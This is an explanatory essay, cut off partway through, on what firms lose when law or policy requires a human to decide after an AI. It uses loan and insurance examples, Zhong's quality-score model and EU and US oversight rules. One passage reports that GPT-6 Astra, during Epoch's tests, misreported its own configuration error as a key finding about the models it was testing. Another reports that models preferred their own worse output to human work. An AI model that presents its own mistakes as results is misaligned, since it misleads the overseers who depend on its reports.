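# What firms lose when a human must make the final decision

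## The question: what is lost when a human must decide last

Many firms now divide a single decision between a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A bank, for example, can decide a loan application in four ways. A loan officer can decide alone. An AI system trained on the repayment records of past borrowers can decide alone. The officer can decide after seeing the AI's score for the application. Or the officer can judge the application first, and the AI can then confirm or reverse that judgement.

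The bank uses the same officer, model and file whether the officer or the model goes first. The order determines who makes the final decision, which is the choice that takes effect and that nobody in the sequence can then change. An arrangement is *human-last* if the AI acts or recommends first and a person then decides. It is *AI-last* if a person judges first and the AI's decision then stands. It is *full automation* if the AI decides every case without a person taking part.

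Custom, company policy and law often push firms to have a human decide last. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty US government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. Law also influences the choice indirectly, the paper adds, for example through liability rules that lower a firm's legal risk when a person is involved. How much a firm loses under such a requirement, if anything, is a separate question from whether the requirement is wise.

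In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a handbook chapter on the economics of advanced AI, Hadfield and Koh (2025) asked how much efficiency we give up if we are "constrained to have humans make final decisions". The question follows their account of a model by the economist Zhong, in which whoever fixes the most errors relative to the new errors they introduce goes last. Hadfield and Koh judged that, as AI stood in September 2025, this rule would usually put a human at the end. They saw "nothing inevitable" in that, and expected that further progress could reverse the order or leave people out altogether. The chapter sets out problems for other economists to work on, and it neither estimates the loss nor gives a method for doing so.

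### Defining the loss

The efficiency loss is the result of the best available arrangement minus the result of the best arrangement that keeps a human last. If V stands for the result, in whatever unit the firm cares about and with higher values better, then:

efficiency loss = V(best available arrangement) − V(best arrangement that keeps a human last)

The loss can never be negative, because arrangements in which a human decides last are among the available ones. Suppose a bank finds that its officers, working after the AI, do better than the AI alone. This shows that full automation was not the bank's best option, not that the loss is negative. The bank still does not know whether some other arrangement would have done better than both.

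To measure what is lost by requiring a human to decide last, the comparison must also use the best process that meets that requirement. A bank might give its officers three minutes per file and a screen that hides the applicant's income. If it then compares their decisions with the AI's, the gap will partly reflect these poor working conditions, which the bank could fix while still letting officers make the final decision. Only the gap that remains after such fixes is due to the requirement. The bank could also hide the AI's score and let officers decide unaided, since a human would still decide last, so misleading AI recommendations need not count against the requirement.

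To apply the definition to invented figures, suppose the bank handles 1,000 applications, an average mistake costs it $2,000 and an hour of an officer's time costs $40. The table also includes an arrangement called *selective automation*, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Officer hours | Cost of errors and time |
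|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 140 | 500 | $300,000 |
| AI alone (full automation) | 100 | 0 | $200,000 |
| AI, then officer (human-last) | 105 | 300 | $222,000 |
| Officer, then AI (AI-last) | 90 | 500 | $200,000 |
| AI decides 800 cases, officers 200 (selective automation) | 85 | 100 | $174,000 |

In the human-last row, the officers correct 30 of the AI's 100 mistakes but overturn 35 of its 900 correct decisions, which leaves 105 wrong decisions. Selective automation gives the best result in the table, and the AI-then-officer sequence is the better of the two arrangements that keep a human last. The efficiency loss is the difference between these two results, which is 20 wrong decisions, or $48,000, per 1,000 applications.

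### Three comparisons that people confuse

A reader could take three different losses from the same table, and each answers a different question.

Comparing human-last with AI-last isolates the effect of order, because both arrangements include the officer and the AI. The gap of 15 wrong decisions therefore comes from who goes second and what each can see when deciding. This comparison comes closest to the idea of a sequence in which each party can correct the other.

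Full automation removes both the person's final say and the person's contribution, so comparing it with a process in which a human decides last doesn't separate the effects of the two. In the invented bank, the gap is only 5 wrong decisions. From this gap alone, a researcher would conclude that requiring a human decision barely hurts accuracy, even though the AI would have made 10 fewer errors if it had used what the officers know. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a person's judgement is worthless because an AI working alone beats a person with AI advice. The person may have had useful knowledge but combined it badly with the AI's score.

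Human-last and selective automation differ in which cases a person sees. Under selective automation, officers still make the final decision on the 200 files that are hard for the AI, so requiring a human decision makes a difference only for the 800 where the AI was confident. The two arrangements differ by 20 wrong decisions. Because people keep part of the work, a firm can gain a great deal from selective automation without doing anything that its staff or customers would recognise as replacing humans with machines.

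The efficiency loss, as defined above, is measured against whichever of these alternatives performs best. A study that tests only one of them gives a lower limit on the loss, provided it also finds the best human-last arrangement. If its human-last arrangement is poorly designed, the study may overstate the loss.

### Errors, money and hours

The answer can depend on whether loss is measured in wrong decisions, money or hours. The invented bank makes 90 wrong decisions with AI-last and 100 with full automation. The two tie in money, because the officers' 500 hours cost as much as the 10 avoided mistakes save. Hours alone always favour full automation, so a figure for working time means little without one for accuracy. An officer who reads every file and changes nothing doesn't reduce accuracy, but the bank still pays for the officer's time.

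Some errors also cost more than others, which the $2,000 average in the example doesn't show. Refusing a borrower who would have repaid costs the bank the interest it would have earned, while lending to one who defaults can cost it most of the loan. An arrangement that makes fewer mistakes can therefore lose more money if its mistakes are more expensive.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. A refused applicant may lose a house, and the bank's accounts won't record it. In a companion question, Hadfield and Koh ask how such outside effects should enter the judgement of what counts as an error. Crootof and colleagues list other jobs a human in the process may do besides correcting errors, such as answering for the outcome, treating the applicant with dignity, or slowing things down. Measuring the efficiency lost to get these benefits does not show that they are worth less than what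 was lost.

A firm loses nothing from a requirement to put a human last if it would have done so anyway. The best available arrangement is then a human-last one, so the two terms in the definition are equal. If Hadfield and Koh were right about 2025, many such requirements caused no loss at the time, though they offered this as a judgement, without measurements. A law and a habit can therefore produce the same loss, with only one of them responsible for it. If a bank keeps its officers last out of caution, it would gain nothing from repeal of the legal requirement until the caution went too.

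### What the rules actually require

"A human must decide last" can mean that a person must decide every case, that a person must be able to override the AI, or that a person must make only the adverse decisions, such as refusals. These leave a firm with very different choices. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between a person who can only stop the AI, one who makes the decision at the end, and one who takes part throughout. They argue that European law oversimplifies these differences. They prefer that people take part throughout, but they focus on preventing harm and set aside average performance, so their preference does not show which arrangement gets the most decisions right.

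**A human must decide every case.** The European Union's AI Act has a strict rule of this kind for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* text, as amended to July 2026, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The paragraph does not require anyone to check faces the system failed to match, so a missed identification can go uncorrected. The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where double checking is disproportionate under EU or national law.

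The nearest equivalent for a loan is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. It is looser than the biometric rule because of those exceptions and because of the word "solely", which allows a bank to rely heavily on an AI score as long as a person has a real part in the decision.

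Article 22 has been under negotiation during 2026. The European Commission proposed replacing its prohibition with a more permissive provision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text from the member states dropped that change. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament expects to reach its own in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The existing article remains in force until the member states and Parliament agree on a text.

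**A human must be able to override.** Paragraph 4 of Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the wider class of "high-risk" systems. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. A loan officer who reverses a refusal gives the applicant a loan, but stopping the system leaves the applicant without a decision.

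Paragraph 4 does not require a person to look at each case, and it does not specify how many overrides would show that the power to override is real. A bank could let the AI decide thousands of applications while one trained officer watches for faults. The paragraph does require that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which suggests that the drafters doubted the power to override would be enough on its own.

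None of this binds lenders yet. EU legislators postponed the rules for credit assessment and other high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the date as 2 December 2027. The double check on biometric matches takes effect the same day.

**A human must make the adverse decisions.** American states have applied this requirement to health insurers, which use AI to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning. Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement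 and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

The Arizona law does not cover approvals, so an insurer may automate all of them. It also sets no minimum time for a review and does not require the director to form a view before seeing the AI's. The enacted text never mentions AI, though an earlier version would have prohibited its use in denials outright, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) nonetheless presents the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker, which is roughly its effect for denials on grounds of medical necessity.

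The law probably adds less of a burden than it appears to. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* summary, a licensed medical director already had to make and sign any denial of prior authorization, the approval that some treatments need in advance. For those requests, the law adds only the requirement to review each denial individually and with independent judgement. It may make a bigger difference to claims for care already given.

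Other states have worded the requirement differently. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed such laws in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen. Washington's law, in effect since June, allows only a licensed clinician to deny prior authorization on medical grounds, according to the National Law Review. Alabama's, in effect since October, bars AI from being the sole maker of coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). That wording appears to cover approvals as well as denials. How far any of these statutes reach is uncertain because the federal employee benefits law, ERISA, overrides much state law on the subject.

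The form of the rule changes the loss even when the people and the software stay the same. Suppose the invented bank's AI would refuse 300 of the 1,000 applicants, 40 of them wrongly. If officers had to review only those refusals, and they corrected errors and overturned correct decisions at the same rates as before, they would approve about 12 good borrowers and about 10 bad ones. The bank would end with 98 wrong decisions and 90 hours of review, at a cost of $199,600. Its loss against selective automation would be at most $25,600, compared with $48,000 when officers had to decide everything. The loss could fall further if the bank also sent officers the approvals about which the AI was unsure. If the rule required only that an officer be able to override the AI, the bank could use selective automation and lose little more than the cost of keeping a competent officer available, plus the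 cost of any mistaken overrides.

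## A model of who should decide last

The rule Hadfield and Koh relied on comes from Hongda Zhong, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) is a theoretical article about decisions that pass through several layers. Each layer is a person or a technology that can correct the errors it receives but may also introduce new ones. Zhong asks which layer should have final authority, and says the answer applies to settings such as loan screening and tenure review.

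The problem is older than modern AI. One item in the article's reference list compares Airbus and Boeing flight controls. In normal flight, an Airbus's computers prevent the pilot from exceeding set limits, whereas Boeing's computer-controlled airliners let the pilot exceed them by pushing hard enough on the controls.

### How one layer changes the error rate

Suppose a bank sorts loan applications by a crude rule, such as a minimum income, and some of the decisions are wrong. A loan officer or an AI system then reviews each decision. The *correction rate*, c, is the probability that the reviewer fixes a wrong decision. The *new-error rate*, n, is the probability that the reviewer changes a right decision to a wrong one.

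If a share e of the decisions arrive wrong, the reviewer leaves e(1 − c) of them wrong and spoils (1 − e)n of the right ones. Together these give:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)n = n + e(1 − c − n)

A reviewer who accepts every earlier decision has c = 0 and n = 0, so the error rate does not change. A reviewer who ignores the earlier decision has c + n = 1, so the error rate after review is n, whatever it was before. A credit score calculated from the application alone is a reviewer of this second kind. If it decides last, the officer's earlier judgement makes no difference, and AI-last gives the same result as full automation. AI-last can have an advantage only if the AI takes the officer's judgement into account. Most reviewers who look at the earlier decision fall between these two extremes, with c + n below 1.

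### Why the order matters

Now let the decision pass through two reviewers, a human (H) and a machine (M), which here means the AI. If the AI goes first, the error rate after its review is n_M + e(1 − c_M − n_M). The human then reviews those decisions:

human-last error rate = n_H + [n_M + e(1 − c_M − n_M)](1 − c_H − n_H)

Exchanging the letters gives the other order:

AI-last error rate = n_M + [n_H + e(1 − c_H − n_H)](1 − c_M − n_M)

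Multiplied out, both lines contain the same term in e, namely e(1 − c_M − n_M)(1 − c_H − n_H). It cancels when one line is subtracted from the other, which leaves:

n_H + n_M(1 − c_H − n_H) − n_M − n_H(1 − c_M − n_M)

Most of the remaining terms cancel too, and the result is short:

human-last error rate − AI-last error rate = c_M n_H − c_H n_M

This gap formula follows algebraically from the set-up above rather than being quoted from Zhong's article, but it leads to Zhong's rule. The gap is positive, and the AI should decide last, whenever c_M/n_M is greater than c_H/n_H. The ratio c/n is the *quality score*, and whoever has the higher score should decide last.

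The product c_M n_H is the share of cases in which the human would change a right decision to a wrong one and the AI would correct it if it reviewed the case afterwards. These errors remain when the human decides last. The product c_H n_M is the share in which the AI would introduce the error and a human reviewing afterwards would correct it, and those errors remain when the AI decides last.

The formula does not include the starting error rate e. Two banks whose reviewers had the same rates would therefore lose the same number of percentage points by putting the wrong reviewer last, even if one bank had a good sorting rule and the other a very bad one.

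### A worked example

In an invented example, the crude rule gets 30% of decisions wrong. The AI corrects 80% of the errors it receives and spoils 4% of the right decisions, so its quality score is 20. The officer corrects 60% and spoils 6%, which gives a score of 10.

| Arrangement | Error rate after first review | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 16.20% | 16.20% |
| AI alone (full automation) | 8.80% | 8.80% |
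| AI, then officer (human-last) | 8.80% | 8.99% |
| Officer, then AI (AI-last) | 16.20% | 6.59% |

The two orders differ by 2.4 percentage points, as the formula predicts: 0.80 × 0.06 − 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.024. Having the officer decide last therefore leads to 240 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applications.

When the officer goes first, they help lower the final error rate from the AI's 8.80% to 6.59%, but when the same officer goes last, they raise it to 8.99%. That 0.19-point increase is less than a tenth of the 2.40-point difference between the two orders.

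Hiring more officers would not remove the loss. Suppose the bank hires two officers who have the same rates and err independently. If the AI reviews between them, the final error rate is 8.24%. If both officers review before the AI, it is 5.84%. Both rates are lower than with one officer, but they are still 2.4 points apart, because swapping the last two reviewers changes the final error rate by the same amount whatever error rate reaches them.

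The same reasoning extends Zhong's rule to chains of any length. Swapping two adjacent reviewers reduces errors whenever the earlier one has the higher score. A swap near the start of the chain helps less than one at the end, because later reviewers would have caught some of the errors it prevents.

### When a last human does harm

A last human improves the result only by fixing more decisions than they spoil. Let x be the share of decisions that are wrong when they reach the human. The human fixes c_H x and spoils n_H(1 − x), so the human does harm when:

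x / (1 − x) < n_H / c_H

The left side is the odds that a decision reaching the human is wrong, and the right side is the reciprocal of the human's quality score. In the worked example, the odds are 0.088/0.912, or about 0.096, which is slightly below the n_H/c_H of 0.1, so the officer does a little harm. Odds of 0.1 correspond to an error rate of one in eleven, so this officer helps only if the AI's error rate is higher than that.

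The condition also explains the result at the invented bank described earlier. The officers' correction rate was 30% and their new-error rate was about 3.9%, so the right side of the condition is 0.13. The odds of error were 100 to 900, or 0.11, which is lower, so the officers added more mistakes than they corrected.

As the AI improves, the left side of the condition shrinks. The right side depends only on the human, so a person whose review once helped can start to do harm without changing. The table below applies the condition to the officer from the worked example as the AI improves.

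| Wrong on arrival, per 1,000 decisions | Officer fixes | Officer spoils | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 48 | 128 |
| 88 | 53 | 55 | 90 |
| 50 | 30 | 57 | 77 |
| 10 | 6 | 59 | 63 |

With 200 errors per 1,000 decisions reaching the officer, the review is worth having. With 10, the officer can fix very few errors and introduces new ones among the 990 correct decisions, so the final error count is six times what the AI alone would have produced. Improving the AI still lowers the final error rate, but with diminishing effect, and it can't push the rate below 6%, the rate at which the officer turns correct decisions into errors.

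That new-error rate also limits how much the order can matter. In the gap formula, c_M can't exceed 1 and c_H n_M can't be negative, so the gap between human-last and AI-last can't exceed n_H, and it reaches n_H only if the AI is perfect. The harm a last human does compared with the AI alone also can't exceed n_H, because a person can spoil at most a share n_H of the decisions.

Firms can use this as a quick check. If a bank knows that its officers change 1% of the correct decisions they receive into wrong ones, then having the officers decide before the AI, or removing them, would prevent at most one error per 100 decisions. This limit applies only to the number of errors, not to the cost of the officers' time.

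### What the last position demands

Deciding last takes a different skill from removing many errors. *Optimal Integration* reports that the final layer has the highest quality score but may not reduce errors the most, because its role "hinges on minimizing new errors".

Suppose the bank in the worked example instead tells its officers to overturn the AI only when they are nearly certain. They now correct 30% of the errors that reach them, half as many as before, but spoil only 0.5% of the right decisions. This raises their quality score from 10 to 60, well above the AI's 20, so they should go last even though the AI does nearly all the correcting. The AI reduces the error rate from 30% to 8.80%, and the officers then reduce it to 6.62%.

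An AI can therefore be far more accurate than a person and still be the wrong choice to decide last. The example also shows how much of the loss a firm might avoid while still letting a human decide last. The cautious officers' 6.62% is almost the same as the 6.59% the bank could reach by putting the AI after the original officers. Real officers could achieve this only if they were good at telling when they were right. If their certainty had little to do with their accuracy, a stricter threshold would reduce good and bad corrections alike.

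Zhong's model also lets people choose how hard to work. In the best plan, people in early layers exert less effort and concentrate on correcting errors, while people in later layers exert more effort and concentrate on avoiding new ones. The original example suggests why. If the officer goes last and their new-error rate rises by one percentage point, the final error rate rises by 0.91 points. If the officer goes first, the final rate rises by only 0.11 points because the AI corrects most of the added errors. A higher correction rate also helps more in the last position, but the difference is smaller. Each extra point lowers the final error rate by about 0.09 points there, against 0.05 in the first position. A rule that a human must decide last therefore puts people in the position where their carelessness raises the final error rate most.

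Zhong concludes that generative capabilities make an AI system more likely to be the best final decision maker and reduce the need for costly human input. One plausible reason is that generative systems have a higher correction rate, because they can write a corrected answer where older software could often only flag a problem. Zhong also warns that these systems can hallucinate, or confidently produce falsehoods. In the model, a hallucination that replaces a right decision is a new error, and a few such errors can offset a high correction rate. If the AI in the worked example turned 8% of right decisions into wrong ones, instead of 4%, its quality score would drop to 10, equal to the officer's, and the order would no longer matter.

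### Do the rates stay the same in either position?

The gap formula assumes that a reviewer's c and n stay the same when the reviewer's position changes. This is probably its weakest assumption, for both people and AI.

A sensible officer who learned that the AI was wrong only once in 100 cases would overturn it less often, which would reduce the harm in the last row of the table above. The prediction that having a human decide last becomes more harmful as AI improves therefore depends on people not adjusting enough. They may well not, since Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident.

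An AI's rates may change too. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models each attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. The models had one attempt per task, no human help and about as much context as a new employee would have. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a newer round, none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

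That preference matters most if the AI decides last. An AI that goes first has no human work to reject. An AI that reviews a person's decision may replace a good answer with its own worse one, and the new-error rate measures how often this happens. Suppose the AI in the worked example keeps its 4% new-error rate when it goes first, but has a higher rate when it judges the officer's work. If that higher rate reaches about 6.9%, AI-last is no longer better than human-last. The AI alone, at 8.80%, would then do slightly better than either sequence.

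Epoch's finding does not show how large the rise would be. Its tasks were open-ended work that people graded against a standard, whereas Zhong's model concerns decisions that are either right or wrong. A preference for one's own report is also not a measurement of the new-error rate. Older models have shown a similar pattern. According to the newsletter *AI Research Briefs*, a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose AI-written product descriptions over human-written ones in 87–88% of comparisons, and AI-written scientific abstracts in 77%. Those choices are errors only where the human's text was better.

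If rates do depend on position, a firm can't predict how the reverse order would perform by measuring its officers and its AI in the current order and applying the gap formula. The starting error rate also no longer cancels out, so two banks with the same reviewers could have different losses.

### Do the two make the same mistakes?

The formula also assumes that a reviewer can correct errors another reviewer missed as reliably as any other errors. In practice, the errors missed in a first review are often the hard ones. If the AI accepts a forged payslip as real, the officer may accept it too.

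When the human and the AI share blind spots, whoever decides second corrects fewer of the other's errors. This is true in either order, so shared blind spots alone do not favour putting the human or the AI last. They do make it more likely that a last human does harm. Suppose the officer in the worked example corrects only 30% of the AI's errors, because the two tend to miss the same things, and still overturns 6% of its right decisions. The final error rate is 11.6%, nearly three points worse than the AI alone. This officer would help only if more than one in six of the AI's decisions were wrong.

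People may also give too much weight to an AI's agreement. If an officer and an AI rely on the same misleading document, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, but the officer may take it as independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect and includes it in a model of how people combine their own information with an AI's advice.

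Overlap is a particular problem if the same AI appears twice, such as when it drafts a decision, a person edits the draft and the AI then approves the final version. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of one AI can repeat the same mistake within a firm and across firms. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an AI failing to catch its own error during Epoch's October tests. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

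Errors that don't overlap have the opposite effect. An officer who can phone an applicant's employer may be especially good at correcting the mistakes an AI makes from the file alone, so the officer's correction rate could be higher after the AI than it was on the original decisions.

### Do all errors cost the same, and who says what is an error?

The model counts every wrong decision equally. A human who decides last can raise the error rate and still save money if the errors they fix cost more than the ones they introduce. Per 10,000 applications, the officer in the human-last row of the worked example fixes about 528 of the AI's errors and introduces about 547 new ones. Suppose the fixed errors are mostly loans to people who would have defaulted, at $4,000 each, and the new ones are mostly refusals of good borrowers, at $2,000 each. The officer's corrections then save about $2.1 million,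 and the new errors cost about $1.1 million, before wages.

A firm can adapt the harm condition by multiplying the right side by the cost of a typical new error and dividing it by the cost of a typical fixed one. Here that halves the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, and the officer passes easily. If new errors typically cost more than fixed ones, counting errors would understate the harm the officer does. A single quality score can't capture this because it doesn't record which kinds of error a reviewer tends to fix or make.

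The model also requires a right answer. Hadfield and Koh describe its setting as a choice between two actions in which the right one is known and only the execution can go wrong. Checking whether a payment matches an invoice is close to this, but deciding whether to make a loan is not, because nobody knows on the day whether the borrower will repay. A bank that lends to an applicant with a 3% risk of default has probably decided well even if that applicant later defaults. If an officer had refused the same applicant, the refusal would look wise in hindsight, and a count based on outcomes would record it as correcting a mistake, even though lending would not have been one.

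For work such as designing a chart or planning a study, whether a change is a correction or a new error depends on whose standard applies. An AI that replaces a colleague's chart with its own has made an improvement by its own standard. Epoch could only tell that its models preferred worse work because its staff had set their own standard. If a firm lets the AI's judgement define what is right, it will always find that the AI's new-error rate is close to zero.

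### Which of the two should go last now?

Epoch's tests partly support Hadfield and Koh's 2025 judgement that the last decision maker was likely to be human. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. They concluded that such output can be helpful, but that a person must still evaluate it and fix each mistake. But they had removed one basic chart-making task from the tests, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch had partly automated that step in its daily work.

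The answer therefore probably differs between tasks within a single firm. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that called for broad judgement. Most decisions that human-last rules govern, such as whether to grant a loan or match a face, are narrow choices between two options, so Epoch's results for open-ended work are a poor guide to them. The tests also scored what the models produced from scratch. An AI that writes a mediocre report might still check someone else's reliably. It might also be a worse checker than its score suggests, given the preference for its own output.

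## When the last human loses nothing, or should stay last

Reviewers in Zhong's model change decisions at fixed rates, even when their changes do harm. An officer who knew that their own changes did more harm than good could accept all of the AI's decisions. One can extend this reasoning to argue that a firm need not lose any accuracy by having a human decide last.

### The copying argument

Suppose a loan officer decides after an AI, and four premises hold:

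1. The officer sees the AI's full assessment, meaning its estimate of the risk and the evidence behind it, as well as its recommendation.
2. The officer gives that assessment the weight its accuracy warrants when combining it with their own knowledge.
3. The officer wants the same result as the bank.
4. The officer works as hard on the case as they would have done in any other position.

The officer can then always copy the AI, and will depart from it only where that improves the expected result, so they do at least as well as the AI alone. They also do at least as well as an AI that decides last using its own data and whatever the officer reports to it. An officer who goes last has the AI's assessment and everything they could have reported, so they can reach any decision the AI could have reached.

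Suppose a bank lends whenever the odds of default are below 1 to 4, a 20% chance. A typical applicant starts at 1 to 9. The AI finds something in the file that triples the odds, to 1 to 3, and the officer learns something in an interview that halves them. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds end at 1 to 6, about 14%, and the bank lends, whether the officer or the AI does the last multiplication. Ficco and Karamychev (2005), in *Evaluation Problem versus Selection Problem in Organizational Structures*, proved a similar result for two rational screeners who choose among several candidates. If the second screener sees everything the first saw, both orders do equally well.

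The argument covers only the quality of decisions, not the cost of making them. If a firm's decisions are less accurate because a human decides last, at least one of the argument's premises must be false. The AI's message may be too coarse, or the human may give it the wrong weight, have aims that differ from the firm's or make too little effort.

The same test applies to an AI that decides last. The bank loses nothing if the AI receives all the officer's knowledge, weighs it correctly and pursues the bank's aim. Effort is rarely a problem, because software doesn't get bored. Giving the AI all the officer's knowledge is harder, because the officer may be unable to write down what made an applicant's story unconvincing. The AI's aim can also differ from the bank's if the bank trained it to predict defaults but also cares about something else.

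### When the message is only yes or no

Suppose the AI in the example passes on only the word "refuse". The officer can't tell the applicant with a 25% risk from another whose risk the AI put at 80%. If a reassuring interview halves each applicant's odds of default, the first applicant's risk falls to 14% and the second's to 67%, so only the first should get a loan. But the officer has to treat the two alike, and will get one of them wrong.

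Papastavrou and Athans (1992), in *On optimal distributed decision architectures in a hypothesis testing environment*, studied the smallest version of this problem. Two detectors each make a noisy observation of the same thing. The first sends a yes or no to the second, which combines the message with its own observation to make the final decision. One detector is better, meaning it catches more real cases at the same rate of false alarms.

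Whether the better detector should go last depends on the type of signal and on how likely each of the two possible states is. Putting it last lets the final decision use its full observation, so only the worse detector's observation is reduced to a yes or no. Papastavrou and Athans proved that this order is best for signals with exponential distributions, and their calculations suggested that the same holds for a common type of bell-shaped noise. They also built a counterexample in which, with both states equally likely and both kinds of error equally bad, the pair erred in 20% of cases with the better detector first and 21.25% with it last. When one state was two and a half times as likely as the other, putting the better detector last gave fewer errors, 17.9% against 18.3%.

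The detectors were the same in both cases. The starting error rate cancels out of Zhong's gap formula, but here the best order depends on how common each state is. A bank might in principle need one order in a boom and the other in a recession.

Letting the first detector send one of three messages instead of two also changed the answer, so that the better detector belonged last even when the states were equally likely. The worse detector could observe only three different things, so three messages were enough to report everything it observed, and the copying argument then applied in full to the better detector.

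The differences in this counterexample are about a percentage point or less, but such differences can be large in relative terms. In a second construction, the pair can err 0.1% of the time with the better detector first and 0.5% with it last. The ratio between the two error rates can grow without limit, but only as both rates shrink towards zero.

Most firms should probably improve the message passed to the final decision-maker before worrying about who decides last. A bank can easily show its officers a probability instead of a recommendation. Getting an officer's full impression of an interview into a model is much harder, which is a reason to put the human last even when the AI is more accurate.

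A firm may also lose nothing by having a human decide last when it is choosing one candidate from many. Ficco and Karamychev considered two screeners who can't share what they saw, such as an engineer whose technical reports a salesman can't understand, and showed that the more accurate screener should go first. That screener forwards only the candidates who look good, and the second picks one who looks good to them too. This works as well as if the two could share everything they saw. If the less accurate screener goes first, they may reject someone the other would have ranked top. So if a firm has one vacancy and an AI reads applications more accurately than a recruiter, the best order in this model is the AI first and the recruiter last, and requiring a human to make the final decision doesn't reduce accuracy.

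### When the adviser tries to be right on its own

An adviser that can only answer yes or no must choose a cut-off, and the one that makes its own decisions most accurate may not be the most useful to the next person. Seo, Raman and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades*, modelled two agents who decide in turn. Each sees a noisy private signal, and the second also sees the first one's decision. Each tries to make its own decision correct and holds a belief, possibly mistaken, about how common the two possible states are. The second assumes the first shares its belief.

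In one example, the true probability of one state was 30%. If both agents knew this, the second erred in 22.14% of cases. Its error rate was lowest, at 21.86%, when the first agent believed the probability was 38% and the second believed it was 23%. The first agent's mistake shifted its cut-off so that the second could learn more from its decision, and the second's mistake partly compensated. The gain is under 0.3 percentage points, but it suggests that a bank should set its AI's cut-off for refusals by how well the officers decide afterwards, not by how well the AI decides alone.

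Seo and colleagues then asked how well ordinary human bias would suit each position. People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, so the researchers fitted a standard curve for this bias to the ideal beliefs. The best-fitting curves added at most 0.09 percentage points to the error rate when the first agent had the clearer signal, but up to 1.87 points when the last agent had a much clearer one. The researchers concluded that an AI with a clearer signal than the human makes a good adviser, and that a noisier AI should "perhaps counterintuitively" go last.

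This is nearly the opposite of a remark they quote from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that humans and machines can be combined "provided the machine has the last word". The result is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on how well a family of curves fits, not on how any actual person's beliefs are distorted. But it does show that greater accuracy alone doesn't justify giving an AI the final decision.

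### When a person counts the same evidence twice

Two independent opinions can be worth far more together than separately. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one opinion is available and it flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%. Whoever decides last needs the other's opinion, but it makes no difference whether the doctor or the AI goes last.

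The danger comes when the person treats opinions as independent when they are not, which is the correlation neglect described earlier. Amin and colleagues measure the overlap in evidence as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If an AI relies on ten facts and the officer has read six of them, the overlap is 60%, and an officer who neglects it counts those six facts twice.

Their formulas show who should decide as the AI improves. The table applies them to a person whose own evidence is as informative as the background knowledge everyone starts with. The AI's strength is how informative its evidence is compared with the person's.

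| Overlap | Person should decide alone | Person should decide with the AI | AI should decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | AI strength below 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| 60% | AI strength below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| 80% | AI strength below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

A human makes the final decision in the first two arrangements, so a firm that must keep a human last loses nothing in those ranges if it hides the AI's assessment when the person would misuse it. The firm starts to lose in the last column. At 80% overlap, the loss begins as soon as the AI knows more than the person, because the person gains little from the AI and double-counts a lot.

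A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse than the AI, however strong it became, and the last column would disappear. The authors therefore recommend teaching people to recognise shared evidence, designing screens that separate new information from what people already know, and training AI to predict what people miss. Their thresholds show when full automation beats a biased human who decides last. They do not model an AI that decides after hearing from the person, which might beat both.

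### When the final say makes people work harder

The fourth premise of the copying argument was that the officer works equally hard in either position. If people work harder when the decision is theirs, a firm may do best by letting a human decide last, even though the AI would make better use of the same information. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) sets out the conditions under which this happens.

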